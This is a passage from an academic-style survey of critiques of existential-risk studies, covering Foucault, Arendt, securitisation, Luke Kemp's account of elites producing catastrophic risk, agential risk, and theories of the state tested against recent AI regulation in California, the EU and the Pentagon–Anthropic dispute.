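In 1976, Foucault distinguished a sovereign's power to take life, by executing criminals or sending subjects to war, from a newer power to foster it, which he called "biopower". Since the eighteenth century, states have counted births and deaths, fought epidemics and tried to improve the health of whole populations. He used "biopolitics" for the way political calculation came to include life itself. The same concern for a population's health could lead officials to eradicate cholera or, as in Nazi Germany, to exterminate people they regarded as a disease in the national body. His account is therefore a warning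 to anyone who offers to protect the life of the species, though Zimmer's own criticism is of political theorists who ignore extinction.

The hydrogen bomb did not fit Foucault's scheme. A ruler who uses a large thermonuclear arsenal to the full destroys the population whose life the state is supposed to guarantee, while one who holds back gives up the unlimited right to violence that traditionally defined sovereignty. Foucault had a similar fear about engineered viruses, after biologists learned in the early 1970s to combine genes from different organisms. A few months after raising these problems in a lecture, he complained that political theorists were still obsessed with the sovereign and needed to "cut off the king's head".

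Zimmer infers that thermonuclear weapons made the old idea of sovereignty obsolete. That goes too far, because nuclear-armed states have fought many wars since the 1950s and have usually decided for themselves when to start them. Zimmer grants that wars continue, but says they now risk escalating until everyone is dead. He also has rather little of Foucault's writing to work with, since by his count Foucault published only ten pages on biopolitics in his lifetime and discussed nuclear weapons on three occasions.

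His reading is more useful as a partial answer to Hobson and Corry. Foucault thought that an atomic scientist such as Robert Oppenheimer could speak as a specialist and still address everyone, because the nuclear threat affected everyone. Zimmer calls this a "contingent" kind of universality. It depends on the fact that people built weapons able to kill everybody, not on a shared human essence, which Foucault rejected. Before the hydrogen bomb, no political mistake could kill everybody. A large enough nuclear war could now kill both a president and a subsistence farmer, even if they have almost nothing else in common.

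People are less equally exposed to a disaster when it is smaller. In a milder famine, the president would eat and the farmer might not. Shared danger also doesn't give anyone the right to choose a remedy for everyone else, and experts don't represent humanity just because their warnings may concern all of it. Foucault called the experts who hold the power to benefit life or destroy it "absolute savants", and Zimmer adds today's synthetic biologists and AI researchers to the group.

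### Arendt and the wish to be safe for good

In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods (2021) draw on Hannah Arendt, the German-American political thinker who analysed totalitarianism, to attack the wish for permanent safety. On their reading, people are always a danger to one another, and no political system can get everyone to agree and renounce violence. Rulers who want complete safety from other people must therefore make them predictable, which means ending politics. Arendt described the concentration camps as laboratories in which totalitarian regimes tried to change human nature.

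Schuster and Woods conclude that genocidal thinking comes from attempts to solve existential risk once and for all and to impose a predictable, controllable definition of the human. They prefer what they take to be Arendt's alternative, building durable public institutions and working towards shared long-term goods. Such institutions would make people less dangerous to one another without guaranteeing an end to the danger.

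Schuster and Woods also object that Bostrom's 2002 scheme leaves out genocide. He classed it as a "local terminal risk" because it destroys one people and not all of humanity. They answer that the perpetrators of genocide want to remove a way of being human from the Earth for ever, which seems very much like a permanent loss of potential. They make a similar complaint about the field's claim that scholars have neglected catastrophe. In 2013, Bostrom had found fewer than 50 papers on human extinction in the database Scopus, against 900 on dung beetles. When Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020, they found 100 papers on human extinction and 2,103 on dung beetles, but also 7,166 on genocide, so whether scholars have neglected catastrophe depends partly on which catastrophes are counted.

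Bostrom distinguishes the death of one people from the death of everyone, and he adds a rule that preventing existential catastrophe should generally come first. The complaint about genocide has more force against the rule than against the distinction. The two kinds of death are different events, and a word that covered both would be less useful to someone studying either, but a researcher can distinguish them without accepting the rule.

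The argument from Arendt is stronger against some plans for reducing existential risk than others. Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a very low level and keep it there. Much of the risk comes from what free people may do with technology, so it is fair to ask how anyone could keep it low for centuries without controlling them. Telescopes that look for asteroids and stockpiles of vaccines don't raise this problem. Some lasting solutions don't require changing human nature, but Schuster and Woods treat lasting safety and control over human nature as a single project.

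Arendt's view of extinction was also more troubled than their use of her suggests. Zimmer describes Arendt's unfinished draft of a sequel to *The Human Condition*. She had always held that politics involves freedom, and therefore mistakes. In earlier centuries, when one community ruined itself, others survived and could learn from its disaster. After the hydrogen bomb, she doubted whether politics and the survival of the species were still compatible. She wrote of a "secret hope" that people might somehow dispense with politics before it destroyed them all. Durable institutions are a good answer to dangers that leave someone to repair the damage, but they are much less reassuring against a danger they must prevent every time.

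### A virus and a colony

Hobson and Corry mention a bad record of violence in the name of humanity and civilisation, but they don't examine a specific case. Comparing a famous success with a famous abuse would be useful.

The eradication of smallpox permanently ended a danger that had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and it left politics intact. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958. The World Health Organization stepped it up in 1967, with help from both superpowers, and declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The member governments had voted for the campaign and ran most of the vaccination in their own countries. The campaign also had a clear end, and countries stopped routine vaccination once the virus was gone. It still involved some abuses. The historian Paul Greenough has documented vaccinators in South Asia who forced their way into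 homes in the campaign's last years and vaccinated people who resisted.

This success supports universal aims better than it supports securitisation, because most of the work was ordinary public health. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is closer to what Sears had in mind. He studied it as a case in which the great powers agreed to take extraordinary action for everyone's safety. Belfield questions whether the convention was a success. The Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The appeal to humanity produced a ban but no authority strong enough to enforce it, which is nearly the opposite of the outcome that Hobson and Corry fear.

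Their fear fits the Congo much better. In the 1880s, King Leopold II of Belgium persuaded other governments to recognise his personal rule there, partly by promising to end the slave trade and spread civilisation. His agents then forced Congolese villagers to collect rubber and enforced the quotas by taking hostages, mutilating people and killing them. Historians disagree about the death toll, but many estimates run into the millions. Leopold made the appeal, chose the measures and kept the profits. He appealed to foreign governments, so the people who suffered under the measures had no chance to refuse them. Even the Belgian parliament had little control over the colony until Belgium took it from him in 1908.

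But Leopold's opponents used universal language too. In 1890, the American historian George Washington Williams accused Leopold's government of "crimes against humanity". Banning the word "humanity" would have hindered Williams as well as Leopold. The more important difference between the Congo and the smallpox campaign is who could refuse. Two cases can't prove a general rule, and the vaccinations in South Asia show that a government's consent may mean little for a particular household. Still, in securitisation theory an audience can be any group whose agreement the speaker needs, and the critics worry most when that group excludes the people who will bear the burden.

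### Aims or institutions?

Most of the critics' objections therefore concern institutions. Hobson and Corry hope for a way to value and nurture all lives, including future ones, and Schuster and Woods want long-term public goods. None of them opposes preventing a nuclear war. They could support a measure without contradicting themselves if it had a narrow purpose and an end date, and if the people it affected could reject it.

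Some scholars try to build such limits into the theory. In her *Symposium introduction*, the political theorist Rita Floyd presents her theory of just securitisation, which sets out when it can be right to treat an issue as an emergency. These criteria are useful, but they leave open who should apply them, and a government that judges its own emergency measures will often find them justified.

Better institutions alone wouldn't remove the objection, because part of it is to the aims themselves. Lewis-Jones writes that existential security "dismisses the value of human futures" in which advanced civilisation has collapsed. On that view, a few million people living contentedly as farmers and fishers after a nuclear war would add nothing to what existential security protects. Schuster and Woods cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already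 lived through much of what others dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation. People with that history might support a ban on nuclear weapons and still reject the claim that human life has value only while advanced civilisation lasts.

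## Tracing catastrophic risk to industries, militaries and elites

Hobson and Corry complained that speaking of humanity as one vulnerable species can obscure who produces a danger. Luke Kemp, who wrote *Democratising Risk* with Cremer, has tried to identify who does. In "Agents of Doom", an article for BBC Future in October 2021, he argued that a few powerful organisations create most human-caused catastrophic risk. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) places the same idea in a history of states and empires going back about five thousand years.

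CSER, the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked, quotes the article's main claim that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power". In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp names the groups he has in mind, including the fossil fuel industry, big tech and the military-industrial complex (the armed forces and the companies that supply them). He denies that humanity as a whole or human nature creates these threats.

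*Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) gives the fullest account of how this works, using the case of climate change. Oil companies profit from extraction while everyone shares the risk. The industry paid scientists and set up fake community groups to cast doubt on climate research, and several of the largest companies suppressed studies by their own staff. Lobbyists then held up international rules for about three decades, while governments and firms built more power stations and pipelines that would be expensive to abandon. The risk grows even though nobody involved wants a catastrophe, because the companies want the profits and have enough influence to protect them.

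Kemp extends the pattern to every human-made catastrophic hazard. In each case, he writes, responsibility is concentrated and the producers have helped thwart society's response. He concludes that reducing risk will ultimately mean curtailing the producers' political power. He finds this hopeful, because a few culprits should be easier to target and curbing them could also make the world more equal.

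Kemp works in the field, so his thesis is some evidence against the charge that nobody there explains who produces risk. Whether his explanation is right depends on how concentrated the production of risk is, and on what follows if it is concentrated.

### How few producers?

Nuclear weapons fit the thesis best. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that nine states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025. Russia had 5,459 and the United States 5,177, together about 87% of the total. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's approval.

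A country's share of the warheads doesn't measure its share of the risk, though. India and Pakistan had about 350 warheads between them, under 3% of the total, but they have fought several wars and still dispute a border. If a nuclear war between them is much more likely than one between Russia and the United States, their share of the risk is larger than their share of the warheads.

Climate risk can be traced to companies, countries or individuals. The Carbon Majors database, which traces emissions to fuel and cement producers, linked 36 companies to about half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement in 2023. Kemp cites figures showing that ten countries account for over 75% of cumulative emissions, while six countries and one region of 18 countries hold over three quarters of fossil fuel reserves. Kemp also cites figures showing that the richest 1% of people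 produced 15% of emissions between 1990 and 2015, and the richest 10% produced 52%.

Tables of emissions by producer, by country and by individual divide up much the same carbon in different ways. Suppose Saudi Aramco pumps a barrel of oil and a commuter in Osaka burns it as petrol. The emissions count under Aramco in the first table, Japan in the second and the commuter in the third. None of the tables is wrong, but they assign the same emissions to different parties, so they can't all be added up as evidence against one small group.

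The figures for individuals fit the thesis least well. The richest tenth of humanity was more than half a billion people, too many to be the "small, powerful band" that Kemp blames. He also reports that the richest 1% emit over twice as much as the poorest half of humanity. If that held for the whole period, the poorest half produced under 7.5% of emissions, and the people between them and the richest tenth produced over 40%. The figures show a great injustice towards the poorest half, but not that a tiny elite emits most of the carbon.

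A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, train the most capable AI systems, because training takes enormous amounts of computing power and electricity. AI has no agreed unit of danger comparable to warheads or tonnes of carbon, so counting developers is little help in working out how the risk divides among them. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model. A few companies might therefore keep making the most advanced systems while thousands of others decide how to use them.

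### Lone destroyers and large institutions

Other research started with individuals and small groups instead. Torres (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, complained that scholars had studied dangerous technologies but said little about who might use them. Torres called the missing subject "agential risk" and illustrated it with two imaginary worlds. In world A, nearly everyone has access to many kinds of weapons that could destroy the world. In world B, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. World B looks safer if one considers only the weapons, but not if psychopaths live there and the people of world A are peaceful.

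Torres argued that most terrorists would not try to destroy the world, because their goals require people to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have united Ireland by wiping out humanity. North Korea's leaders would have similar reasons to avoid a nuclear winter that ruined their own harvests. That leaves rarer types, such as fanatics who think the world must be destroyed before it can be saved, or ecoterrorists who want to rid the biosphere of humans. Torres also included some negative utilitarians, who hold that morality is about minimising suffering and might infer that a world without people would be best. In a later paper, *Agential risks and information hazards* (2018), Torres proposed a simple test of whether someone would press a button that instantly killed every human being.

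In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman found no known group with both the will and the means to destroy humanity. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, is a doubtful example of a group that wanted to kill everyone, though writers on existential risk often cite it as one. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members and concluded that they expected others to bring about a nuclear apocalypse, and hoped to survive it and then rule Japan. Kallenborn and Ackerman still saw a danger, because terrorists with modest means could sabotage someone else's rescue effort, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid.

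Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) treats a malicious biological project as a series of steps, all of which must succeed. Money, staff and legal protection improve the odds at every step. Although weak actors are much more numerous, Sandberg and Nelson conclude that powerful ones currently pose most of the risk because they are much more likely to complete every step.

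An invented example shows how quickly the difference grows. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a small group has a 50% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. A strong actor with a 90% chance at each step succeeds with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. Measured by expected successes, one strong actor outweighs some 350 weak ones, although it is less than twice as good at any single step. (The chance that at least one of 350 weak groups succeeds is only about 29%, because a few of the expected successes would coincide. Matching the strong actor on that measure takes about 440 groups.)

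The result is very sensitive to the numbers. If better tools raised the small group's chance at each step from 50% to 70%, its overall chance would be nearly 3%, and about a dozen such groups would together pose about as much risk as the strong actor. Sandberg and Nelson accept that technology may change their conclusion in this way. The comparison also assumes that both actors try. If the strong actor were a thousand times less likely to try, each small group would be the greater danger. Few governments want to kill everyone, as Torres's point about North Korea suggests, though a malevolent ruler might want to and might control a state that already has the means.

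The chain model therefore gives Kemp less direct support than it appears to. Sandberg and Nelson compare actors who intend a catastrophe, whereas the companies and armies Kemp describes create the risk of one while pursuing other goals. His thesis needs evidence that ordinary business and military planning produce more risk than sabotage or terror, but it doesn't need a high estimate of institutional malice. The evidence is strong for nuclear war and climate change.

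Accidents complicate the matter further. Torres imagines a world of ten billion people in which 500 have access to a doomsday button, and each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that someone presses it within a decade is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. With nine people, the same formula gives less than 9%. Institutions differ from individuals, and nine arsenals with thousands of staff offer many opportunities for error. But the arithmetic explains why most governments want to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. If every state had its own arsenal, power would be much less concentrated and the world would probably be more dangerous. It therefore makes more sense to criticize the existing nuclear powers for facing too few checks than for being too few in number.

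### Causing, profiting and being able to stop

Torres sorts agential risk into terror and error, but a coal-fired power station that runs as its engineers intended fits neither category. Natalie Jones connects catastrophic risk with global justice in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (2023), a chapter in the same volume as Kemp's on ecological breakdown. Dividing the costs of climate change fairly requires knowing more than who emitted what.

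"Responsibility" can mean that someone caused a risk, profited from it or was able to stop it. Often a person is responsible in one of these senses but not another. A retired nurse profits from climate change if her pension fund holds oil shares, but she can't close a well. A Victorian mill owner helped to cause it without knowing, and can no longer be held to account. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. He had not created the danger of accidental war and did not profit from it, but for a few minutes he had the power to make it much worse or to help stop it.

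Concentration figures measure only roughly who causes a harm. Blame also requires some knowledge of the harm and a reasonable alternative. A remedy requires someone who can stop the harm, whether or not they deserve blame. Kemp's best example is an oil company that knew about global warming, sold the fuel, kept the profits and worked to prevent regulation, since it was responsible in all these senses. He then also calls whole industries and the rich responsible, though they can be responsible in one sense without being responsible in the others.

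An obvious objection is that consumers share the responsibility. Most of the emissions that Carbon Majors attributes to a company occur when its customers burn the fuel to heat their homes or drive to work. Kemp replies that the idea that "we are all to blame" was partly a deliberate strategy by ExxonMobil and others to shift responsibility onto consumers. He also cites research suggesting that a very affluent elite sets the consumption norms that the rest of society follows. The reply is convincing about the companies that misled people, because customers who had heard the truth in the 1980s might have voted for different energy policies. But it doesn't follow that the industry created the demand, since people burned coal for warmth long before fossil fuel companies began lobbying.

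Voters sometimes block climate policy without help from oil companies. In 2018, the French government planned to raise fuel taxes, and the "yellow vest" protests forced it to drop the increase. Many of the protesters were drivers from small towns who had few alternatives to a car. Kemp could fairly answer that the government had recently cut taxes on wealth, so inequality helped to sink the policy. That would make the elite part of the explanation, but many ordinary people still opposed paying more for petrol.

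Voters are less responsible for a risk when their government keeps information about it secret. Americans have elected presidents of both parties who maintained the nuclear arsenal. But the issue has decided few elections, and the public knows little about the war plans, so these votes are weak evidence that Americans accept the risk.

Another difficulty is that rivals may replace anyone who stops. Suppose an oil company that supplies 2% of the world's oil closes all its wells. The price rises, and other companies pump enough to replace perhaps half the missing oil. World production falls by only 1%, so the company's share of output overstates what it could achieve alone. AI developers make the same argument about their competitors, and generals have made it about enemy arsenals for decades.

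The argument from replacement has some force as a defence of a single company, but it fails as a defence of the whole industry, because the members can't all be harmless on the grounds that the others would have done the harm anyway. If other firms would step in, punishing one may achieve little, while a rule that binds every firm at once could achieve a lot. Governments are usually the ones able to make such a rule. Kemp's hope that a few culprits will be easy to target is therefore reasonable only if someone can restrain them together.

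Kemp describes ecological risk as largely a matter of public risks and private benefits. That is too simple for fossil fuels, which have also provided heat, transport and fertiliser to billions of people who own no oil shares. Kemp does cite good evidence against fossil fuels today. One estimate is that particulate pollution from burning them caused about 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012. Another puts the health costs of coal power in the United States at between 0.8 and 5.6 times the value it adds to the economy. If climate damage is ignored, coal's value would slightly exceed its health costs at the low end of that range and fall far short of them at the high end. Since renewable energy is now cheap, these figures are strong grounds for replacing fossil fuels quickly, but they are weaker evidence that earlier generations got nothing from them.

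People disagree about whether nuclear weapons benefit the public at all, and knowing who owns the warheads doesn't settle the question. Supporters of deterrence believe that fear of retaliation has prevented another war between great powers since 1945. If they are right, everyone has benefited, including people in countries without warheads, but if they are wrong, the world has accepted an enormous risk for very little.

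### Goliath's Curse and its reviewers

In Kemp's history, a "Goliath" is a hierarchy in which an elite dominates other people, whether it rules a single city or an empire. *Goliath’s Curse* (2026), Stephen Harold Riggins's review in Peace Magazine, explains how such hierarchies arise. Farmers grow grain, which is easy to find, store and steal, and they find it harder than hunters and gatherers to walk away from a bully. Whoever controls the food and the best weapons can demand obedience, and inequality then grows. The curse is that large, centralised hierarchies are unstable. Kemp gives the average lifespan of a mega-empire as only 155 years, and he argues that the more oppressive a society was, the more its people had to gain from its collapse.

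"Agents of Doom" is about who produces hazards such as warheads and greenhouse gases, while much of the book is about vulnerability, and why societies run by elites break down under shocks. A reader could therefore accept that a few companies produce most AI risk and still doubt that inequality brought down Rome, or accept the claim about Rome and doubt the one about AI.

Kemp supports the historical claim in his chapter on ecological breakdown with the case of Caracol, a Maya city-state that went through two similar droughts. It survived the first with few signs of trouble, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The biggest difference seems to be that warfare and inequality were tearing the city apart by the time of the second. Comparing a city with itself is sensible because the location and much of the culture stay the same. But the comparison can't separate the effect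 of inequality from that of war, and it covers only one city.

The choice of cases is also a problem. If a society must be dominated by an elite to count as a Goliath, every Goliath will have been unequal, including those that lasted for centuries. Inequality can then explain why one fell before another only if it was greater, or rising faster, in the one that fell first.

Reviewers differ over how much weight inequality carries in Kemp's book. Mongabay's podcast page *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025) calls it a primary cause of the ecological collapse of societies over the past 12,000 years. The political scientist Ikenberry's *Foreign Affairs* review, *Goliath's Curse* (2026), lists it as a common factor along with territorial overreach, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership. The longer list is easier to believe, but it gives less support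 to a policy aimed at elites alone, unless elites are also responsible for the other factors, as Kemp evidently thinks they often are.

Two historians of the ancient world, Eric Cline and Walter Scheidel, praise the book on Penguin's *Luke Kemp* page. Scheidel writes that he had always hoped someone would write it. These publisher's endorsements are evidence that specialists take the project seriously, but they hardly test its argument.

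Riggins is more critical in his review for Peace Magazine, where he calls the history strong and the section on the future weak. He thinks Kemp exaggerates the harm that inequality does and says little about the cultural achievements that give life meaning. Kemp's account of Cahokia, a large Indigenous city near modern St Louis, emphasises human sacrifice and the fear that the city inspired. Riggins takes a kinder view of the mound builders, based on illustrations of their world. Neither impression is much evidence about whether inequality caused the city to fail.

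Riggins's doubts about the future matter more for existential risk. Kemp puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at between 20% and 50%. Riggins suggests that past collapses may be no guide to the next one, and notes that Kemp calls the modern world an intensification of the past but contradicts this elsewhere. He also considers the book less relevant to readers who fear nuclear annihilation. That is awkward, because nuclear weapons are the hazard whose ownership best fits Kemp's thesis. Another country's missiles could destroy even a prosperous and equal country, so the history of fragile empires helps much less with this danger than an account of who controls the missiles.

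Resilience's review *Goliath's Curse* (2026) calls Kemp's account important but criticises him for not identifying the path people urgently need to take. Riggins found ideas for change in the last part of the book, though he thought activists would already know most of them. Kemp's own evidence partly explains why such a path is hard to identify. The companies he calls easy to target have spent decades defeating attempts to regulate them. Governments are the obvious bodies to restrain a dangerous industry, but states owned most of the 36 companies behind half the emissions in 2023, as well as all of the warheads.

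## What a theory of the state would add

Kemp wants governments to restrain the companies and armies that produce catastrophic risk. But governments command the armies and own many of the companies, so his plan needs to explain when they would impose such restraint. Critics think existential-risk studies lacks this explanation. Bostrom explained why two states with nanotechnology might enter an arms race, but he treated each state as a single player. A theory of the state would explain when officials within each state create, ignore or reduce a risk.

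Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, noted that researchers had proposed many reforms but had hardly studied the people who would carry them out. Much of the literature explained governments' neglect of these risks by psychology. For instance, people judge probabilities from past cases, and there are no past cases of human extinction. On this view, governments are making a mistake, and a new institution, such as a commissioner for future generations, could help them correct it. A theory of the state adds the possibility that officials understand the danger but keep it because their ministry gains from it, in which case better advice will achieve little.

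### Government as remedy and as source

In *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*, the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh argues that well-run governments have to prepare for extreme events because private citizens underestimate them. He worries most about populism, since populists distrust experts, public agencies and international bodies, and gain from division. He therefore recommends electoral reforms such as compulsory voting and ranked ballots.

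The economist Christopher Coyne, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, objects that Leigh assumes government is the solution. Governments built nuclear weapons, and Coyne holds them solely responsible for the threat of nuclear war. They also produce "public bads", he argues, such as the Pentagon's greenhouse gases. Interest groups can capture regulators whoever is in office, and voters may still choose populists when voting is compulsory. Coyne puts more trust in ordinary people, citing the worldwide movement for nuclear disarmament.

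Coyne is right about the warheads, and Leigh's focus on populists can't explain why moderate governments also built and kept them. But the disarmament movement worked by pressuring governments, since nobody else could dismantle the weapons. Coyne's best example therefore shows why citizens should watch the state closely, but not that they can manage without it.

### Four theories and one imaginary law

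Political scientists and economists have several competing theories of why governments act as they do. Suppose a parliament is considering whether to require a licence for any experiment that makes a virus more dangerous.

Pluralists, such as the American political scientist Robert Dahl, think policy mostly follows the pressure of organised groups. A group that wins on one issue may lose on the next, because its opponents can organise too. The economist Mancur Olson explained why some opponents never do. In a small group with a lot at stake, each member has good reason to help, while in a huge group everyone can leave the work to others. The victims of a future pandemic are an extreme case, since they don't yet know they will be victims. Pluralists would expect the biotechnology companies to defeat the law until another organised group, perhaps insurers or the laboratories' neighbours, had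 its own reasons to fight for it.

Structural theorists, many of them Marxists, think companies would often win without lobbying. Governments need jobs and taxes, and both depend on private investment. The sociologist Fred Block argued in the 1970s that capitalists don't have to rule, because officials of any party will avoid frightening investors. A minister who has never met a lobbyist would still drop the licensing law if it might lead the companies to build their laboratories abroad. The law would have a better chance if other countries passed it at the same time.

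A third group of scholars starts with war. Max Weber defined the state as the organisation that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate force in a territory. Charles Tilly argued that European rulers built their tax offices and bureaucracies largely to pay for fighting one another. Theda Skocpol added that officials who face foreign rivals may pursue their own aims against the wishes of the richest classes at home. Political scientists call this state autonomy. These scholars would expect the government to overrule the companies if it thought the viruses were a security problem, and then to exempt the army's laboratories.

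Public-choice economists, such as James Buchanan, assume that officials care about promotion, budgets and re-election much as other people care about pay. They would expect the health agency to fight for the power to issue licences even if it also funded the experiments, and politicians to prefer a law that they could announce before the election and whose costs came only afterwards. They can easily explain a general who defends a useless weapon because his command depends on it. Skocpol would find him harder to explain, because the weapon does nothing for the state.

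A reformer needs to know which theory is right. If pluralists are right, the reformer should recruit the insurers, but structural theorists would advise talks with other countries first. An independent licensing body makes most sense if officials serve their own interests. And if states care mainly about military strength, the army's exemption is the part of the law that most needs attention.

### Evidence from inside government

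In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson (2016) objects that the agency running a particle-collider experiment also decided whether its risk was acceptable, a situation that public-choice economists would expect. American regulators often step in when a private product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Yet a national laboratory started up the collider in 2000 after one risk model had given a chance of at most one in 10,000 that it would create a particle that might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's own report called this a comfortable margin of error, and its authors later lowered the figure to one in 100,000. Johnson calculates that a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone equals more than 700,000 certain deaths. Those figures are upper limits, and he accepts that the real probability is small.

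Johnson argues that the physicists might not have been careful enough even though they would have died along with everyone else. He compares them to a space shuttle astronaut who stayed on the upper deck to watch re-entry, although his seat was beside the escape hatch and his job in an emergency was to open it for the crew. The astronaut shared the danger, but six other people bore most of it. A physicist might reasonably accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death for the experiment of a lifetime, since the average American runs roughly that risk on the roads every year. The rest of humanity would run the same risk but gain much less from the experiment.

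The courts offered little protection. When opponents tried to stop NASA from launching the Cassini probe, which carried plutonium, a federal court checked only that the agency had considered the dangers. It would not "second guess" NASA's judgement that they were acceptable. Johnson wants judges to decide such cases on their merits, because a judge has no stake in the experiment.

The collider had no obvious military use and no large industry behind it, so it fits public choice better than the other theories. But Johnson also draws on psychology, and the case can't show whether the physicists acted out of self-interest or made an honest mistake about the risk.

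In late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams asked 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology about such problems. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others came from companies and civil society. Most doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a catastrophe, and several thought that reform would come only after a disaster.

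Their explanations support several theories. A person with United Nations experience described international officials who focus on whatever is in the news and compete with other agencies for bigger budgets, much as public-choice economists would expect. The director of a campaigning organisation warned that safety rules in one place might send businesses elsewhere, which fits the structural theory. An adviser on international policy stressed how strong politics becomes when strategic interests are involved, as in nuclear weapons agreements.

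But when Nathan and Hyams pressed them, the interviewees resisted explaining everything by power. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time for anything beyond the next task. Another had helped a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, and the change sent a significant sum to research on the ethics of catastrophic risk. The member of Congress the aide worked for neither cared about the subject nor understood it. None of the four theories would have predicted this, because they explain decisions by pressure or interest, and this decision involved very little of either.

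Chances like this probably disappear once large interests are involved. At the level of whole societies, Nathan and Hyams list economic and strategic competition as obstacles and list no opportunities. They also warn that 16 interviews can't support general claims about policymaking. People who make policy for a living may overestimate what good policy work can achieve.

### Planetary weapons and national protection

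Sears looked for the cause in weapons technology. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he set out a theory called historical security materialism, a name he took from the American political scientist Daniel Deudney. Marx had argued that the forces of production shape a society's politics, and Sears argued that the "forces of destruction" determine which political units can keep people safe, and by what means. For example, once cannons could break city walls, small walled towns could no longer protect their people, and larger states took over the job.

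In Sears's view, nation-states can no longer protect their people from threats such as nuclear war, just as walled towns eventually stopped being an effective defence. Governments still rely on armies and the balance of power for protection.

The mismatch is real, but it doesn't predict when governments will respond to it. Walled towns disappeared partly because stronger neighbours conquered them, and other towns could see what had happened. The system of states has no outside competitor to force a similar change, and if it fails badly enough, nobody may be left to build a better one. Sears evidently saw this gap in the argument, because he later developed a separate theory of why great powers fail to act. Global Policy's *Two meetings* recalls that he presented it at a conference on the last day of his life.

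Other scholars have suggested reasons for the failure. Uchaev and Kvartalnov studied the debates on atomic control in the 1940s and on climate between 1987 and 1992, and found that policymakers tended to "eternalize" the threats, treating them as lasting features of the world. Lewis-Jones thinks nuclear weapons have become part of some states' identity, so that giving them up would threaten that identity.

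The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, gives a more ordinary reason, which is that the leaders of nuclear states believe disarming unilaterally would destroy them politically. A balanced treaty should avoid that risk, but Carnegie reports an aversion even to balanced restraint, which gives some support to Lewis-Jones. But Washington and Moscow have made deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals since the 1980s, so neither identity nor fear of voters can always be decisive.

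In *Bounding Power*, Deudney is more concerned with what should replace the present system. He thinks security requires avoiding both anarchy, in which nobody restrains rivals who might attack one another, and hierarchy, in which nobody restrains the ruler. He calls the alternative "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another, and his main model is the founding of the United States. As weapons reach further, the area that needs such an order grows, and he concludes that the world now needs a government built on mutual restraint.

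In his review of Deudney's *Bounding Power*, Inoguchi (2008) admires the argument but can't see how the world would get there without a good deal of violence or a rigid hierarchy. He asks who would persuade the nuclear states to give up their weapons. Deudney's theory is therefore more useful as a standard for judging remedies than as a forecast. Applied to the Baruch plan, for example, it would have raised the awkward question of who would restrain the authority that controlled everyone else's atomic work.

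### California and Brussels

Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have dealt with AI developers often enough to give the four theories a rough test.

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic had endorsed it. Pluralists would expect a strong bill to fail against a nearly united industry and a mild one to pass once the industry had split. Structural theorists would expect the same outcomes, since the mild bill was unlikely to drive investment out of California. Newsom could have been responding to both lobbyists and worries about investment,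 so we can't tell from these two bills which theory is right.

They do count against a prediction from public choice. George Stigler argued that established companies often welcome regulation because it burdens smaller competitors. Most of the duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so Anthropic supported a law that weighed more heavily on itself than on a new rival. (A company may still prefer a light rule now to a heavy one later.)

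The European Union was bolder. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can order a dangerous model off the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. European governments accepted this, though a structural theorist might have predicted that they would never risk it. France, Germany and Italy did argue in 2023 for letting the makers of such models regulate themselves, partly to protect European start-ups, but they failed.

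The simple version of the structural prediction failed, but a more careful version still holds, because most leading developers are American and fining them threatens little investment in Europe. Public-choice economists can explain the Commission's enthusiasm for regulation more directly: it has no army and a small budget, so regulation is its main source of power. A large fine would be better evidence than the power to impose one, especially if the US government objected.

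### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic distinguishes the theories better. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company then sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and in March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. This barred the company's products from the department's contracts.

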